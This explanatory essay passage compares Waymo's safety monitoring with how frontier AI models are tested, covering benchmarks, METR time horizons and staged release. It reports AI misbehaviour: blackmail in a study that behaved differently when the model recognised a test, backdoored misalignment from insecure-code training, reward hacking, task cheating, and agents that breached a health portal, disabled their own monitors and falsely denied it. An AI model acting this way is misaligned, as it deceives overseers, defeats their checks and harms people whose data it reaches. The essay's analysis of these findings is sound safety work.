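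ISO 21448 also covers field monitoring after release, in which the company watches for hazardous behaviour and corrects it. This is easier for Waymo because it owns all its cars and doesn't have to wait for owners to visit a dealer. It decided on the construction-zone recall on June 8, began installing the new software on June 16 and had updated every driverless vehicle by June 29.

Monitoring can find a problem before anyone is hurt. On September 22, 2025, a Waymo car slowed to 5 miles per hour for a school bus, then drove on before the bus had retracted its stop arm. Waymo identified this through field monitoring, according to NHTSA's *Part 573 Safety Recall Report 25E084*, and updated its software late that year. But in November 2026, NHTSA opened an inquiry into whether the update had worked. Claims Journal reports that most of the violations happened after Waymo said it had deployed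 the update.

A company learns only from recorded events. California DMV's *Order to Adopt*, a set of rules for autonomous vehicles in public use, defines a data recorder that stores sensor information for the 30 seconds before a collision. A recorder that did only this would have stored nothing about the closed-lane entries, since none ended in a collision. Companies can record much more, but a car that does not recognise a construction zone may log the drive as ordinary.

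The people around the cars bear much of the risk. SFist (2026) quotes a passenger, Elliot Slade, whose car entered a closed freeway and "sped up to highway speeds through construction trucks" while police chased it. Slade had chosen to ride in the car, but the construction workers and the children getting off school buses had not. The public also benefits if driverless cars cause fewer injuries overall, as Waymo's crash record suggests, but a lower average does not compensate the workers who face a new danger.

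California's order shifts some of the burden of proof back to Waymo, because the restriction stays in place until the company shows the DMV that it has taken effective corrective action. KQED reports that the restriction applies to testing as well as passenger service, so Waymo has to gather much of its evidence in simulation and on closed courses. No construction workers are at risk there, but the cars will meet only the closures that Waymo's engineers think to build.

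## What do these limits mean for testing the most capable AI models?

Waymo's engineers can count crashes per mile driven. Developers of general-purpose models, such as those behind ChatGPT and Claude, have no comparable unit because people use the same model to write software, draft contracts and ask about their symptoms. Companies also run models as agents, which work through long tasks on a computer with little supervision. Developers test models for all these uses mainly with benchmarks, which are fixed sets of tasks with a scoring rule.

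### What the error bars cover

If a model answers 400 of 500 benchmark questions correctly, its score is 80%, with a 95% interval of about 3.5 percentage points either way. The interval accounts for luck in the choice of questions, since another 500 of the same kind would give a slightly different score, but not for the possibility that the questions are unlike the work people will give the model. Many benchmark papers leave out even the first kind of error. *Measuring what Matters* (Bean, Kearns and colleagues, 2025) reviewed 445 language-model benchmarks from leading conferences and found that 16% used uncertainty estimates or statistical tests to compare results.

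METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI models, does publish intervals for its best-known measure, the time horizon, which Kwa, West and colleagues (2025) introduced. METR times skilled people on a set of mostly software tasks, gives the same tasks to a model, and fits a curve of the form

P(success) = 1 / (1 + (t/h)ᵏ)

Here t is the time people need for a task, k sets how quickly success falls as tasks get longer, and h is the model's time horizon, the value of t at which it succeeds half the time. If k is 1, the model succeeds 80% of the time when t is a quarter of h.

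METR's *Time Horizon 1.1* (2026) revised the task set and estimated the horizons again.

| Model | Horizon on old tasks, minutes (95% interval) | Horizon on new tasks, minutes (95% interval) |
| --- | --- | --- |
| GPT-4, March 2023 version | 5.4 (2.5–10.3) | 3.5 (1.6–6.9) |
| GPT-5 | 138 (68–281) | 214 (117–480) |
| Claude Opus 4.5 | 289 (110–1,268) | 320 (170–729) |

Each new estimate lies inside the old interval, so the error bars were wide enough for individual models. But the estimates for older models fell and those for newer models rose, which shortened the estimated doubling time since 2023 from 165 days to 131. The new doubling time is also just inside its old interval, but the two task sets overlap so much that the results should have been closer. METR thinks the new tasks probably come from a slightly different mix of difficulty. Its intervals don't account for a change in the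 kind of task, because it calculates them by repeatedly resampling the tasks it already has.

### What a benchmark's name promises

Construct validity is psychologists' term for how well a test measures what it is supposed to measure. Bean and colleagues apply it to benchmarks such as GSM8K, which is meant to measure multi-step mathematical reasoning. GSM8K consists of grade-school math word problems, and a model gets a point if its final answer exactly matches the key. A model that saw the problems in training can therefore score well without much reasoning. Adding more problems from the same source would narrow the error bars but leave this bias in place, just as taking more readings would not correct the distance sensor that always reads too long.

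Some biases in benchmarks are easy to overlook. Designers sometimes take questions from the AIME, an American mathematics exam that students sit without calculators. The examiners chose numbers that are easy to work with by hand, so a good score does not show how well a model handles harder ones. About a fifth of the benchmarks in the review required answers in a special format, which penalises a model that solves the problem but gets the format wrong.

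Just over half of the papers gave evidence that their benchmark was valid, and fewer than 10% of the benchmarks used complete real-world tasks. Among the papers that defined what they were measuring, almost half used a contested definition. Contested definitions are common for safety properties such as "harmlessness", where two benchmarks can rank the same models differently even if neither contains a mistake.

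These percentages are approximate, because reviewers who read the same paper agreed only moderately. The review stops at 2024 and leaves out tests that companies run internally. A newer study, *What AI Benchmarks Actually Measure* (2026), examines 56 benchmarks by checking whether results agree across tests of the same ability and differ across tests of different abilities. Such comparisons can expose a badly named benchmark, but not a bias that all the benchmarks share.

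### Weak set-ups and recognised tests

A model's score also depends on the software around it, which supplies instructions and tools. When METR changed its testing software, it ran five models on the same tasks under both versions. Two, GPT-4o and o3, did significantly better under the old version. GPT-4o's estimated horizon was 9.2 minutes with the old software and 6.0 minutes with the new.

Elicitation is the effort to bring out a model's full ability. Weak elicitation makes a model look less capable than it is, which matters most when a developer wants to show that the model cannot do something dangerous. A failed attempt shows only that the model failed with that set-up, and users may later find a better one.

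Models can also behave differently when they recognise a test. Anthropic's *Agentic Misalignment* (Lynch, Wright and colleagues, 2025) placed Claude Opus 4 in a fictional company where it had an opportunity to blackmail an executive. It did so in 55% of the runs in which it wrote that the situation seemed real, but in only 6.5% of those in which it wrote that it seemed to be a test. If the model had taken 80% of the runs for a test, the overall rate would have been

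0.8 × 6.5% + 0.2 × 55% ≈ 16%

and more runs would only have confirmed the 16%. The runs may have differed in other ways too, so the comparison does not prove that recognition caused the whole gap. Brinsa (2026), in *AI Safety Scores Measure the Exam, Not the Agent*, describes a more direct experiment by OpenAI on a newer model, GPT-6.1 Sol, in which changing the stated objective of a test moved the score by as much as 74 points.

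Until 2015, Volkswagen sold diesel cars whose software detected laboratory emissions tests and reduced pollution only during them. Researchers found the discrepancy by measuring exhaust on the road. Volkswagen's programmers wrote that software deliberately, but a language model can learn in training to behave differently when tested, without anyone intending it.

Evaluators can look for signs that a model is underperforming on purpose. According to METR's *Progress Report June-August 2025* (2025), an AI review of GPT-5's written reasoning helped METR conclude that the model was probably not doing this. The same review found many cases of cheating on tasks. But such a review can find only what appears in the written reasoning, and METR expected to need considerable further work as models improved.

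### Why capable models are harder to measure

In November 2026, Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues reported in *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* that the time horizons METR measures for AI models are doubling about every 3.6 months. The longest was about an hour in March 2025, and public models now reach up to 27 hours on new, harder tasks whose answers can be checked. On METR's coding and optimisation tasks, models usually match or beat the skilled people who tried the same tasks.

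As models improve, tests run out of tasks they can't solve. The previous task set contained 19 software tasks that would take people more than eight hours, and Claude Opus 4.6 solved 14 of them at least some of the time, according to *I underestimated AI capabilities again*. When a model solves nearly every task, its score shows that it is at least as capable as the hardest tasks require, but little about how much more capable it is.

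Longer tasks are expensive to make. *We're actually running out of benchmarks to upper bound AI* considers 50 new tasks of 32 hours each. Timing two people on every task would take

50 × 2 × 32 = 3,200 hours

of specialist work, and could easily cost over a million dollars before anyone had paid for developing the tasks. METR had already economised here. In the January task set, it had timed people on only 5 of the 31 tasks of eight hours or more, and used estimates for the rest.

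Tasks without a checkable answer are even harder to score, because people have to judge the results. METR asked models to design new AI evaluations and to score philosophical arguments. According to Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026), models are improving at such work, but METR's staff considered none of the AI-designed evaluations clearly useful, and the models were worse than people at scoring the arguments. An evaluator therefore has to choose between precise scores on tasks that resemble only part of real work and rough scores on tasks that resemble more of it.

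### From test tasks to real work

The time horizon depends on assumptions about how the time a task takes a human relates to its difficulty for an AI. *Robustness check of METR's time horizon trend* (ErnestScribbler, 2026) reanalysed METR's data without treating the human times as exact. Random uncertainty in those times widened the intervals by only 14%. But if all the times were wrong in the same direction, by as much as one person typically differs from another, the horizons would shift by a factor of 2.3. That would move the 27-hour figure down to about 12 hours or up to about 62.

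The doubling time hardly changed in this analysis, because it depends on the ratios between horizons, and an error that multiplies every horizon by the same factor leaves those ratios unchanged. The error would not cancel if the people who attempted the hardest tasks were also the most skilled. ErnestScribbler could not test this without more data from METR.

METR's curve assumes that each doubling of the time a task takes humans makes it harder for an AI by the same amount. Fithian (2026), in *On the estimation and validity of AI time horizons*, instead let data from 228 tasks and 26 models determine the curve's shape, and found that difficulty barely rises between 2 and 30 minutes. A small improvement can therefore move a model from a 3-minute to a 30-minute horizon, while moving from 30 minutes to 5 hours takes a much larger one. Running the same tasks more often would have made METR's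 curve more precise without correcting its shape.

The largest assumption is that success in tests carries over to use. *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong* (Naam, 2026) compares horizons inferred from benchmarks with data on how staff at OpenAI and Google use AI at work. At an 80% success rate, the benchmark horizons were 33 times as long as the one observed at OpenAI and 41 times as long as the one at Google. Naam's figures imply that models reached that success rate only on tasks of up to about 12 minutes at OpenAI and 9 minutes at Google.

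The direction of this gap is plausible, because benchmark tasks come with clear instructions and a definite answer. Epoch AI's *Have AI capabilities accelerated?* found faster progress mainly in programming and mathematics, and warned that the speedup may not extend to work that is harder to check. The factors of 33 and 41 are much less certain, because Naam converted a general index of benchmark scores into horizons instead of using METR's measurements, and some of the tasks that staff gave the models may have been impossible for anyone.

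### A surprise from insecure code

In early 2025, *Emergent Misalignment*, by Betley, Tan and colleagues, reported an effect they had found by accident. They had further trained GPT-4o on 6,000 examples in which a user asks for help with a program and receives code containing a security flaw, with no warning. The model learned to write insecure code, as expected, but it also began to give malicious answers to questions unrelated to programming, such as saying that AI should enslave humans.

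After GPT-4o was trained to write insecure code, about 20% of its answers to eight selected questions were misaligned, meaning that they expressed harmful aims or gave harmful advice. The rate was about 6% on a larger set of questions fixed in advance. The original GPT-4o gave no misaligned answers to the eight questions. Insecure code was not enough by itself to produce the effect. When the users in the training examples explained that they needed the flawed code for a computer security class, the trained model did not become broadly misaligned. Another version of the model learned to write insecure code only when a particular trigger appeared in the request. Its other answers were also misaligned only when the trigger was present, so a tester who did not know the trigger would have found nothing wrong.

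Researchers often think a result was obvious once they have heard it. To guard against this, Betley and colleagues surveyed other researchers before publication, giving them a long list of possible experiments and results that included the real ones. The respondents rated the real results as highly surprising, which is good evidence that experts would have given the effect a low probability. The survey cannot show how many would have thought of the effect unprompted, because the list described it.

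Explanations followed within months. OpenAI's *Persona Features Control Emergent Misalignment* (2025) found activity patterns inside the model that corresponded to characters with bad intentions, and one of these patterns largely controlled the effect. Further training on a few hundred harmless examples restored normal behaviour. Anthropic's *Natural Emergent Misalignment from Reward Hacking* (2025) reported that a model that learned to cheat on programming tasks also began to misbehave more broadly. Telling the model during training that cheating was acceptable in that setting greatly reduced the broader misbehaviour, much as the security class had.

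Researchers already knew that extra training could weaken a model's safeguards, so only this particular effect could count as an unknown unknown. Before 2025, developers had no reason to ask a coding model for its views on humanity, but they can now test for the effect whenever they train a model on a narrow task.

### Agents that misbehaved in use

OpenAI's own agents have surprised the company. By October 16, 2026, it had publicly described 19 cases of misbehaviour, most of them from May or June, according to Fortune's *OpenAI discloses four more rogue AI incidents* (2026). In June an agent breached a data portal of Medicare, Australia's public health insurance scheme. Information Age's *Australia plots AI crackdown after OpenAI's Medicare breach* (2026) reports that the Australian government did not learn of this until September. In July OpenAI's own infrastructure was breached while the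 company was running evaluations called ExploitGym, as dprkay (2026) notes in *dprkay's Shortform*.

Four days after Fortune's count, OpenAI described two cases in which agents had treated routine instructions as permission to weaken the systems that monitored them. One agent then falsely denied doing so. ABC News's *OpenAI says its AI agents disabled their own monitoring* (2026) reports that the company suggested the agents might simply have been too persistent in pursuing their tasks, but said it had no satisfying explanation.

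Safety researchers had discussed unauthorised access and evasion of monitoring for years, so these were known hazards with unknown triggers, as closed freeway lanes were for Waymo. As with Waymo's recall notice, nobody can calculate a rate from the 19 cases without knowing how many tasks the agents carried out and how many incidents went unnoticed.

### Forecasts that erred in one direction

Most forecasters have underestimated AI progress. Todd (2026), in *Recent AI progress wasn't overhyped. Almost everyone underestimated it*, scored 18 months of predictions. The general public and superforecasters (people with excellent records in predicting world events) underestimated progress the most. AI experts did better but also expected slower progress than occurred. Only the leaders of AI companies were mostly too optimistic, and what they predicted within six months usually took between 6 and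 18 months.

Superforecasters expected OpenAI and Anthropic to reach a combined annual revenue of $90 billion by the end of 2026, but by Todd's count the two companies passed $100 billion in July. Todd predicted that models would score 32% on FrontierMath, a benchmark of difficult mathematics, by the end of 2026, but they reached 94% by September.

The errors were not independent, so finding so many in one direction is not strong evidence of a lasting bias. The forecasts cover one short period, and revenue, mathematics scores and time horizons all depend on how fast a few companies improve their models. A single misjudgement about that pace could have produced most of the errors.

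Some forecasts have overestimated progress. In *Grading AI 2027's 2025 Predictions*, Lifland and Kokotajlo (2026) scored their own scenario, which had forecast extremely rapid progress. They found that measurable progress had run at about 65% of the predicted pace, and later revised this to 75%. A METR employee's forecast from early 2026 shows how hard it is to correct for past errors. The employee's median guess was that the longest time horizon would reach 24 hours by the end of the year. *I underestimated AI capabilities (again)* explains that a new model reached about 12 hours so soon afterwards that the employee considered the guess far too low. METR's November figure of up to 27 hours is close to the original guess, though it comes from different and harder tasks.

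### Acting before the methods are settled

Ajeya Cotra of METR argues in *Evidence about risk should be transparent* (2026) that current methods cannot support the safety claims people want to check, because there is no settled way to measure whether increasingly powerful systems might undermine human control. Companies report scores on alignment benchmarks, but it is hard to tell whether training has only taught the models to do well on them. The companies' public claims are also too vague for an auditor to confirm or refute. Cotra wants companies and outside investigators to produce much more evidence first, and to publish enough of it for other scientists to draw their own conclusions.

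METR's work shows how difficult it is to test the most capable models. For its *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026), METR had extensive access to internal data, but Anthropic redacted most of the evidence METR found most informative. Mowshowitz (2026) reports in *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027* that METR concluded capabilities were advancing at about twice their earlier rate, with an interval of roughly 1.3 to 3 times.

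Outsiders can check only part of this. dprkay redrew the published chart and found that the points fitted quite well with a jump at Anthropic's largest models, followed by progress at 1.63 times the earlier rate. METR had ruled out a jump with no acceleration afterwards, but dprkay's fit includes both and implies a lasting speed-up smaller than a factor of two. The redacted evidence might help to answer the structural question of which reading is right.

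Osborne and Barez's *Flying blind into the AI age* (2026) also calls for new tools to measure the safety of advanced AI. *Escaping AI's Measurement Trap* (2026), in Issues in Science and Technology, proposes that regulators rely less on benchmarks and more on continuing inquiry, which is close to Cotra's view.

Companies have nevertheless acted on rough thresholds. In 2025, Anthropic, OpenAI and Google DeepMind each released models with extra safeguards against misuse for weapons. Transformer's *AI is advancing far faster than our annual report can track* explains that the companies could neither prove nor rule out that the models were dangerous. Supporters of this approach can argue that a rough estimate with a margin is better than none, since a company has to decide whether to release a model anyway.

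A margin determines what to do when the evidence is unclear. Suppose a company has promised stronger safeguards once AI doubles the pace of its research, and the estimated speedup is a factor of 2, with an interval from 1.3 to 3. The company would add the safeguards now if its rule is to act once any part of the interval reaches 2, but it would wait if its rule requires the whole interval to lie above 2. It can choose the rule before it has the measurement, when it has less reason to favour a convenient interpretation.

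Using rough thresholds seems workable where extra safeguards impose little burden and evaluators can at least measure something related to the danger. Cotra does not oppose such steps, and wants companies to keep slowing down voluntarily when safety requires it. OpenAI and Anthropic both reported doing so after the incidents of 2026. It is less clear whether rough thresholds are enough for loss of control, where evaluators do not agree on what to measure.

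### Engineering methods that carry over

Safety measures that limit harm regardless of its cause transfer best to the most capable models. An agent without access to medical records cannot leak them, whether it has misread an instruction, acquired bad aims in training or been tricked. Recording near misses and paying outsiders to look for flaws in a safety argument also work for a system that nobody fully understands.

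An independent guard for an AI agent must also be one that the agent cannot tamper with. The neural network that flies an aircraft does not try to change the system that keeps it inside its airspace, but OpenAI's agents weakened their own monitoring. Engineers have to assume that a capable agent may find a way to tamper with the guard that they have overlooked. If the guard is another language model, it may also share some of the agent's errors.

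Methods that rely on a long track record work poorly for the most capable AI models. To allow for unforeseen risk, NASA multiplies the risk calculated from a complete list of accident scenarios, and it lowers the multiplier only after many flights of the same design. If AI time horizons double every 3.6 months, the best model at the end of a year has a horizon about ten times as long as the best one at the start. Failure-free use of the earlier model is then weak evidence about the later one, which people will probably give harder and more consequential work.

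Staged release is a partial substitute, because it tests each new model in real use before many people depend on it. By the rule of three, n uses without a serious incident put the upper bound on the incident rate at about 3/n. If the company then allows ten times as many uses, the expected number of incidents in the next stage could be as high as

10n × 3/n = 30

The n cancels, so a longer first stage lowers this number only if the company also expands more slowly. If the second stage is the same size as the first, the number is 3.

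This calculation assumes that the model behaves in the later stage as it did in the earlier one. The assumption fails if people find new uses for it, or if the model behaves well only while it has little access. Staged release lets the first failures happen on a small scale, so it suits mistakes that people can notice and reverse. It offers much less protection against a failure too serious to correct.
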